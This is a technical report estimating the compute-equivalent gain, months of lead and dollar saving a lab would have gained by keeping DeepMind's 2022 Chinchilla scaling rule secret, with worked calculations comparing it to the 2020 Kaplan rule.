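# What a secret compute-optimal scaling law would have been worth to the lab that held it

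## The 2020 and 2022 rules for dividing training compute between model size and data

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The compute needed to train one depends mostly on the size of the network and the amount of text it is trained on. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must be trained on less text, so anyone planning a large model needs a rule for choosing the two. OpenAI researchers published such a rule in January 2020. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a different rule and evidence that the largest models of the time were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind could have kept these findings secret, and this report estimates what that would have been worth.

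### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 2020 rule comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used a collection of web pages with about 1.4 tokens per word.

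At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2, the geometric average of those probabilities is about 14%. No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.

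Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). There is a handy approximation for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, so 4 more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the same calculation for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year. Multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens by 6 gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

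The approximation leaves out some operations, but not many. When DeepMind's team counted every operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Researchers still use the approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls it the standard one.

### The two rules

Kaplan and colleagues studied how a language model's loss depends on its size, data and compute, to work out how best to use a fixed compute budget. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger ones needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that the best use of a large budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where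 C is compute. With 10 times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

The large models of the next two years were trained on little data for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 had 178 billion and DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

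*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) estimates how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. A lab usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it needs the right split before it starts. After training more than 400 smaller models, the team concluded that size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so 10 times the compute means roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. In practice, this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

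The two rules diverge more as compute budgets grow. If compute increases a thousandfold, the 2020 exponents give a model about 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, while the 2022 rule increases both by a factor of about 32. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI had used.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, supported the 2022 exponents and attributed most of the difference from the 2020 exponents to the earlier study's small models and its method of counting parameters. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has also held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differed from the standard formula for its architectures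 by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time.

"Compute-optimal" means only the lowest loss for a given training budget. A lab that expects heavy use of a model may well prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because it costs less to run. Recent small models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. *UberWeb* gives a figure of 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-8B, or 4,500 for each parameter.

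### Why a fixed budget has a best split

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens, and it shrinks as that number grows. These last two terms add up to the reducible loss, L − E, which is the only part that a larger compute budget can reduce. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of training runs.

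Increasing either model size or data has diminishing returns. Since C ≈ 6ND, a lab with a fixed budget that doubles its model must halve its tokens. Doubling a small model lowers the size penalty by much more than it raises the data penalty, but for a very large model the reverse is true. The best size is the one at which a 1% larger model would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as the matching cut in tokens would raise the data penalty. This size is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, a is about one half, which gives the 2022 rule that size and data should grow together.

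*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants in the original paper by reconstructing 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and refitting the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with DeepMind's two other estimation methods and with the ratio DeepMind used in practice. The refit gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which brings the ratio back to about 20 and the exponent a to 0.51.

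The three models below illustrate the best split under these constants. Training each one takes 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND approximation.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 0.177 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

Loss for this budget is lowest at about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. It rises fairly slowly on either side of that point, so a model four times too large or too small has a loss only about 0.02 higher. How much that difference matters depends on how much compute it takes to remove it.

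Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about figures like these. One of them, *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues), found that the formula is accurate for balanced models but drifts by several percent where size and data are most out of proportion. The formula treats the two penalties as independent, but in the paper's measurements they interact. The formula is therefore least reliable for the lopsided models that the 2020 rule produced, and an error of several percent on a loss near 2 is larger than the whole gap in the table. It is hard to say how far off the formula is for Gopher.

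The other problem is extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) call this formula arguably the most popular form for a scaling law, and they tested how well small runs determine its constants. On four real datasets, they looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run. The projections differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. DeepMind was making a similar extrapolation. The largest fixed budget in one of its main experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Gopher's was nearly 200 times larger. A good fit to small models could not establish what would happen at that scale, so the team needed to train a large model.

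### The test: Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for the same compute had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The rounded figures make the budgets look unequal, since 6ND comes to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Most of that difference comes from the rounded token counts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion tokens for Gopher and 1.34 trillion for Chinchilla, and with those counts the two budgets are within about 3% of each other.

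Chinchilla won nearly everywhere:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average over 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Its average also beat the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. The two models scored nearly the same on a few other tests. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, both scored 81.8%.

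Most of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher is probably due to the split, but the two models also differed in other ways. The team gave Chinchilla a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored its parameters at higher precision during training, and slightly changed the tokeniser and the mix of text. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and precision alone clearly beat Gopher's set-up. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which raises the chance that some test passages were in it. For that reason the team put less weight on tests of raw text prediction and more on MMLU and BIG-bench.

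A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP each, the team trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the 2020 recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. Both models had the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but at a budget nearly 600 times smaller than Gopher's. At full scale, Chinchilla and Gopher were still DeepMind's only comparable pair.

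### Compute-equivalent gain, and the secret in question

A lab that is behind can usually catch up by spending more. The extra spending it would need is therefore a more useful measure of the scaling law's value than benchmark points or hundredths of a unit of loss.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the benefit of a new training method by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with the new method uses compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. If a lab using the 2022 rule reaches the same loss with one unit of compute as a lab using the 2020 rule reaches with five, the gain is 5.

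Davidson and colleagues considered improvements that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and assumed that the old method already used its compute optimally. Here the old method is the poor split given by the 2020 rule, so C′ is the compute that a rival still following that rule would need.

The gain also depends on the compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares the two rules on this measure and treats the gain as a function of compute. The rules are similarly efficient at the small budgets that OpenAI studied in 2020, but their efficiency diverges at larger budgets, so any figure for the gain must be given for a specific budget.

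In the hypothetical, it is March 2022, and DeepMind, or another lab in its place, has found the 2022 rule by experiment and checked it by training Chinchilla. The lab does not publish the rule or disclose the size and token count of any model built with it, since those two numbers would reveal most of the secret. Everything else that labs have published by then stays public, including the 2020 rule and the details of GPT-3 and Gopher. Rivals keep using the 2020 rule until they find the better one themselves or somebody leaks it.

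DeepMind's Chinchilla paper published the rule, the formula and the method for finding them, but the model card says the company would not make the model public. Two weeks later, in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to PaLM, another team's newly released model with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. They reported that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of the same compute.

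## Calculating how much compute the better rule saved

The saving depends on what a lab without the 2022 rule would have done instead. It might have followed the 2020 formula exactly, or split its compute the way labs actually did in early 2022. For a budget of GPT-3's size, the compute-equivalent gain ranges from 1.6 to 11, depending on the baseline and on the constants in the loss formula.

### What a lab following the 2020 rule would have trained

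Gundlach and colleagues converted a chart in the 2020 paper into explicit formulas for the recommended model size and token count:

N = 3.6 × 10^-6 × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

At GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule that OpenAI's own researchers had written gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI instead trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

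Part of the mismatch comes from how the 2020 paper counts compute. A training run processes text in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. Larger batches let more chips work at once but use more compute to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore stated their rule in terms of C_min, the compute a run would need with very small batches. At the batch size they considered a good compromise, a run uses twice C_min. A lab following the rule with GPT-3's budget would therefore look up the model size for half that budget, find about 310 billion parameters, and train the model on 170 billion tokens.

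DeepMind seems to have halved the compute before applying the 2020 rule. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, its team took the recommendation to be 4.68 billion parameters, which is close to the 4.6 billion the rule gives with halved compute and well below the 7.7 billion it gives with the full budget.

The 2020 paper's equation for the number of tokens gives yet another answer. Under that equation, efficient training uses 40 billion tokens times C_min^0.26, with C_min in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). At GPT-3's budget this comes to about 280 billion tokens, which leaves enough compute for 186 billion parameters, very close to the actual GPT-3. At Gopher's budget it gives 264 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, which is close to Gopher. The paper's equations have matching exponents but different constants in front of them, so "the 2020 rule" can mean anything from 186 to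 510 billion parameters at GPT-3's budget.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their scaling laws must break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because two of the trends contradict each other at that point. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, and training PaLM took about 29,000. They also noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually train models that are smaller than the rule recommends, and train them for longer.

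For these reasons, the models that labs actually trained are the better baseline for the rivals in the hypothetical. Those models were also fairly close to the 2020 rule. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3 at 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM at 1.44, and judged both close to the 2020 recommendation. The literal formula is still useful for showing where the 2020 exponents would have led at larger budgets.

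### From a difference in loss to a difference in compute

To calculate a gain, one needs to know the smallest budget at which the best split reaches a given loss.

The 2022 loss formula makes this easy. At the best split, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, so the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together as compute grows. The lowest reducible loss for a budget C is then

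R = K × (C/6)^-γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is a constant that follows from A, B, α and β. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the values A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. With these, K is 814 and γ is 0.154, so ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 30%.

The compute C needed to reach a reducible loss R is proportional to R^-6.5, so the calculated gain is very sensitive to the formula's constants. If the formula overstates an old model's reducible loss by 1%, it overstates the gain by about 6.5%. Overstating the loss by 10% nearly doubles the calculated gain.

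### Two published estimates

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2022 scaling law in an appendix to their study of how fast training methods for language models improved between 2012 and 2023. They minimised a loss function for each law at a range of compute budgets, then calculated how much compute the 2022 law needs to reach the lowest loss obtainable under the 2020 law. They estimated that the 2022 law reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. They used PaLM as the upper reference point because OpenAI had probably improved its understanding of scaling laws before it trained GPT-4.

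I think of the 2020 law as a forecast, and this method takes the forecast at face value.

This comparison uses the loss that the 2020 law predicted for its models. The law predicted too low a loss for large models trained on little data, so the comparison will tend to understate the harm of following it.

The two laws' losses are also hard to compare directly. OpenAI and DeepMind measured loss on different text with different tokenisers, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depend on the tokeniser and have no fundamental meaning. At PaLM's budget, their simplest formula for the best achievable loss predicts 1.59 to 1.65, depending on how one counts compute. That is lower than the 1.69 that the 2022 formula gives for a perfect predictor, so this comparison implies that the better rule could never reach the loss predicted for the worse one, however much compute it used. Ho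 and colleagues presumably used another version of the 2020 loss function, since they got a sensible answer, but they do not specify it in their appendix.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid mixing two loss scales by taking only the split from the 2020 paper and putting the resulting N and D into the 2022 loss formula, which they assume is correct. This assumption has decent support. Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study at small scale, leaving out the embedding parameters (the ones that turn tokens into numbers) as OpenAI had done, and got coefficients close to those of 2020. This suggests that OpenAI's team made a biased measurement of the same underlying law.

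The result is a closed formula for the gain, where C is the budget of the lab using the 2020 split:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^-20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the size penalty and the second is the data penalty. The table gives M(C) at six compute budgets. The last column, recalculated for this report, keeps the same split but uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

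| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 split | Tokens under the 2020 split | M(C), 2022 constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million | 6 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 510 billion | 100 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
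| 2.53 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2.3 trillion | 180 billion | 26 | 10 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the 2020 split gives about 23 tokens per parameter, which is so close to the better rule's ratio that switching would save almost no compute. At PaLM's budget, the 2020 split gives less than a tenth of a token per parameter.

Gundlach and colleagues emphasise a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the compute level of 2023. That level comes from a trend line through many notable models. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much compute three years earlier, so 3.7 is not an estimate for a leading lab. The same appendix also gives a shorter approximation for large budgets, M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^-12 × C^0.508, but this leaves out the size penalty. At GPT-3's budget it gives 5.3, less than half the value of the full formula.

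At PaLM's scale, one published method gives 4 and the other 26. Most of the gap probably comes from how each treats a huge model trained on very little text. Ho and colleagues use the loss that the 2020 law predicted for such a model, while Gundlach and colleagues use the much higher loss that the 2022 formula gives. The 26 also depends on reading the 2020 rule without halving the compute. Halving it lowers M at GPT-3's budget from 11 to 5.7, or to 2.9 with the corrected constants.

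Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens, so it was nothing like the model in the last row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is not causal evidence because it is unclear which recipe many developers were following.

### The saving for models as labs trained them

The parameter and token counts of the large models of 2020 to 2022 are public, so one can skip the 2020 formula and ask how much compute a well-split model would have needed to match each of them. The figures below are an original calculation and do not come from any of the papers. Here is the case of Gopher, with the corrected constants:

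1. Training compute: 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP.
2. Size penalty: 482.01/(2.8 × 10^11)^0.3478 = 0.0503.
3. Data penalty: 2,085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658 = 0.1321.
4. Reducible loss: 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 0.1824.
5. Lowest reducible loss for a budget C, with these constants: R = 1,968 × (C/6)^-0.1783.
6. Budget at which R is 0.1824: C = 6 × (1,968/0.1824)^5.609 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.
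7. Gain: 5.04/2.5 = 2.0.

On this estimate, DeepMind could have matched Gopher with half the compute by training a 47-billion-parameter model on about 890 billion tokens.

The same steps give the following gains for four models, with three sets of constants:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 2022 constants as printed | 2022 constants unrounded | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
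| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

PaLM's token count here is calculated from the ratio that Ho and colleagues give. Using DeepMind's figure of 768 billion tokens instead changes the gains by only about 1%.

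The gain depends on a model's ratio of parameters to training tokens as well as on its compute budget. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, but its gain is about the same because Google also trained it on more text. Megatron-Turing NLG used a third of PaLM's compute but has by far the largest gain, because its developers trained a model nearly as large on about a third of the tokens.

The choice of constants matters about as much as the choice of model. Moving from the printed constants to the corrected ones roughly halves every figure in the table. Two separate errors account for this, one of which is rounding. The printed paper gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. D is so large that the rounded value overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical 100 billion tokens. Fixing this alone lowers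 Gopher's gain from 3.9 to 3.1.

The other error is that DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early, and correcting it lowers Gopher's gain further, to 2.0. The original constants implied that the best model for Gopher's budget had 40 billion parameters, while DeepMind's other two methods gave 67 and 63 billion. A formula that favours small models and more data too strongly will also exaggerate how badly compute was split between size and data in the older models. The corrected constants don't have this bias, and they fit the reconstructed data far better than even the unrounded originals (a likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 10^-16).

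The printed and corrected constants give almost the same total loss for Gopher, 1.99 and 2.00 respectively, but different estimates of how much of that loss a lab could remove. The loss due to Gopher's limited data is 0.251 with the printed constants but only 0.132 with the corrected ones, which have a correspondingly larger E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The size penalties are nearly identical, at 0.052 and 0.050.

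When they announced their results, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many findings based on the old constants might need revision, including some from their own research group, Epoch AI. The 2026 revision of Gundlach and colleagues' paper still uses those constants. The last column of the table therefore gives the best available estimate, though it has its own problems.

### What a rival would have needed to match Chinchilla

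A gain of 2.0 for Gopher means that a lab with the rule could have matched Gopher with half the compute. A lab keeping the rule secret would care more about how many times Chinchilla's compute a rival without the rule would need to match Chinchilla. That ratio is larger than 2.0, because the rival's way of scaling is inefficient and becomes more so as it scales up.

Suppose the rival starts with a model like Gopher and scales it up with the 2020 exponents. With the corrected constants, the model reaches Chinchilla's predicted loss at about 620 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute. With the printed 2022 constants, it takes 6.6 times Chinchilla's compute.

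With the corrected constants, a rival that kept training on 300 billion tokens, as several labs had done since GPT-3, would need a model of 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla. With the printed constants, it could not match Chinchilla at any size, because the data penalty for 300 billion tokens (0.251) is already higher than Chinchilla's reducible loss (0.247). This is partly due to rounding. With the unrounded constants, a model of about 120 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla in principle.

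I would not put much weight on the fixed-token case.

 

A lab planning to spend several times Gopher's budget would probably have gathered more text too, as Google did for PaLM, so 2.6 is a more realistic figure than 6.7.

### Testing the estimate

DeepMind's comparison of the two rules at 10^21 FLOP is the cleanest experiment on the split, but the loss formula predicts only a small difference at this scale. The predicted gap in loss is about 0.009 with the corrected constants, equivalent to 1.1 times the compute, and about 0.022 with the printed ones, equivalent to 1.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues show the result as a pair of training curves and do not state the size of the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the gain at Gopher's budget is twofold or fourfold.

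Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla provides a check at full scale. DeepMind measured how well each model predicts the text in The Pile, a public collection from many sources. On the web-crawl portion, Gopher scored 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla 0.667 (lower is better). At about 4.3 characters per token, the figure Kaplan and colleagues give for their own tokeniser, the difference in loss is roughly 0.07. The predicted difference is only 0.026 with the corrected constants and 0.057 with the printed ones.

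The split almost certainly doesn't explain all of the measured difference, since the two models also differed in their optimiser and in several other ways. If it did, the gain for Gopher would be about 7 with the corrected constants. It is hard to say how much to subtract for these other differences. DeepMind found that its new optimiser, AdamW, gave a notably better final result than the older Adam, while Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between the two in a model of 3.6 million parameters. Still, the measured difference is a reason to think the gain of 2.0 may be too low.

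The calculation may understate the gain for two more reasons. First, Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter in the data, below 0.4, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets, which Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain. If models trained on very few tokens for their size do worse than the formula predicts, the calculation understates the gain, most of all for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 0.5 tokens per parameter. Second, DeepMind noticed a slight curve in its results as budgets grew, which suggests that the best models for large budgets may be even smaller than the 2022 rule recommends.

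The corrected constants were fitted to losses read from a chart's colour scale, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is less than three times that. The refit's standard errors are also large, at 1,293 for B, which it estimates as 2,085, and 0.02 each for α and β.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far errors in DeepMind's parameter counts could distort the law. They separately multiplied every count by a constant, added a constant, stretched or compressed the range of sizes, and added random noise, refitting the formula each time. Multiplying the counts changed the recommended number of tokens per parameter but left it steady across budgets. Adding a constant distorted the law more, because it affects small models much more than large ones. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and adding or subtracting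 up to 40 million from every count produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and of E from 1.57 to 1.90. Leaving out embedding parameters, as OpenAI did, is roughly this kind of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the 2022 prescription withstands sizable errors. That seems right, but the size of the saving is less certain. The recommended split depends only on where the loss is lowest for a given budget, whereas the saving also depends on how steeply the loss rises away from that point and on how much of the loss is reducible. With β at its corrected value, a 1% error in reducible loss would change the compute by 8% if α were 0.20 and by 5% if α were 0.48. The real ambiguity in DeepMind's counts was much too mild to move α that far, and it barely changed the constants.

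### A range for the gain

For a lab with a budget close to Gopher's in March 2022, the evidence best supports a compute-equivalent gain of between 2 and 4, and 2.5 is a reasonable single figure. The 2 is the result for Gopher with the corrected constants. The 2.5 is close to the result for Chinchilla with the same constants, which is that a rival would need 2.6 times as much compute to match it. The 4 allows for signs that the corrected formula understates how badly models perform when their size and training data are out of balance, and it matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for PaLM's scale.

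Some rivals would fall outside this range. The gain over GPT-3 or PaLM as trained may be only a factor of 1.6 or 1.7, because GPT-3 had a smaller budget and Google had already moved towards more data. The gain would reach a factor of 10 or more only over a lab that kept using the most literal reading of the 2020 formula at budgets where its creators expected it to fail.

The main source of error is the data penalty for a very large model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The two sets of constants give estimates of it that differ by almost a factor of two, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between their estimated gains for Gopher, 2.0 and 3.9. To measure it directly, a lab would have to train two models at Gopher's compute budget with the same optimiser, tokeniser and mix of text, changing only how the compute is split between parameters and training tokens.

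## Converting the saving into months of lead, money and serving cost

A gain in compute also has a value in time. Suppose a rival needs g times as much compute as DeepMind to match a model, and its training compute grows by a factor of r every year. It catches up after t years, where r^t = g, so

lead time in years = ln(g) / ln(r)

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a twofold gain is worth ln 2 / ln 4.1 = 0.693 / 1.411 = 0.49 years, or about six months.

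### Months of lead

The right growth rate depends on the question. Compute growth alone gives the time a rival would need to catch up by training larger models without improving its other methods. But labs do improve their methods, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 11.5-fold a year, the rate for estimating how far behind a rival would be if it kept improving at the usual pace in everything except the split.

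| Yearly growth | Gain of 2 | Gain of 2.5 | Gain of 3 | Gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, 4.1-fold | 5.9 months | 7.8 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Compute only, 5-fold | 5.2 months | 6.8 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Compute and methods, 4.1 × 2.8 | 3.4 months | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Compute and methods, 5 × 10 | 2.1 months | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The second and fourth rows use newer estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. Raising the growth rate from 4.1-fold to 5-fold a year shortens the lead by only about a month.

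Estimates of progress in methods vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year, with a range of 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His figure includes post-training (training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), and he suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress. His estimate suits a secret found in 2026 better than one found in 2022.

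For DeepMind's rivals in March 2022, the third row is probably the best guide, which makes a gain of 2.5 worth four or five months. The true figure may have been somewhat higher, for two reasons. First, Ho and colleagues' rate covers 2012 to 2023, so it includes the benefit of the 2022 rule, which a rival without the rule would not get. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of the same period, methods improved 2.1-fold a year, and removing the better split lowers that to about 1.9. Second, the largest models were growing more slowly than the trend. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and came nearly two years later, so growth was only about threefold a year. At that rate, with no other progress, a gain of 2.5 is worth ten months.

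A rival with a fixed budget would have to rely on better methods alone. If those methods halved the compute needed every 8 months, the rival would take 8 months to make up a twofold gain and 16 months to make up a fourfold one. Followers may be able to move faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of about 2 months, based on the model that reaches each existing level of capability with the least compute. But that estimate rests on recent models, and applying it to 2022 would be a stretch.

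### Money

A rival with enough cash can buy more compute instead of waiting. If it needs three times as much as the holder to train an equally good model, it can use that much and match the holder straight away. The months of lead and the cost of the extra compute are therefore two measures of the same advantage, and adding them would count it twice.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of at least $4.6 million in cloud compute for training GPT-3 in 2020, or about $15 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, Chinchilla's training run comes to $8.6 million. A rival that scaled up Gopher with the 2020 exponents would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match Chinchilla, which would cost $22 million. The secret would therefore save its holder about $13 million on one run. The saving would be $9 million if the rival needed 2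 times the compute, and $26 million if it needed 4 times.

These are rough figures for a 2021 training run. Google trained both models on its own chips, which presumably cost it less than the cloud price, and the estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs and experiments. Even so, the amount was small for any company that could train such models, and it was shrinking. Pilz and colleagues report that two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match its performance for a tenth of the price.

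PaLM shows that a large compute budget can make up for a poor split between parameters and data. It used 4.3 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Dividing that by PaLM's gain of 1.7 leaves the equivalent of about 2.5 times Chinchilla's budget, split optimally. With the printed 2022 constants, PaLM's gain is 3.6, which still leaves about 1.2 times Chinchilla's budget. According to the loss formula, then, a team that did not use the 2022 rule had trained a better model than Chinchilla within weeks of the paper by using more compute.

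Labs rarely publish the cost of a single frontier run, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, though newer models may well have used more compute. A run that size would cost $7.3 billion at the 2020 price, but chips have since become much cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar roughly every two years, and Epoch AI's trends page puts growth at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these rates imply about nine times as much compute per dollar as in 2020, which brings the cost down to roughly $800 million.

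If a secret had a gain of 2.5, a rival without it would have to spend $2 billion instead of $800 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, so the extra $1.2 billion is about 11 days of spending at that rate.

Applying the gain to a lab's whole compute budget would overstate the saving, because the 2022 rule saves little on small experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

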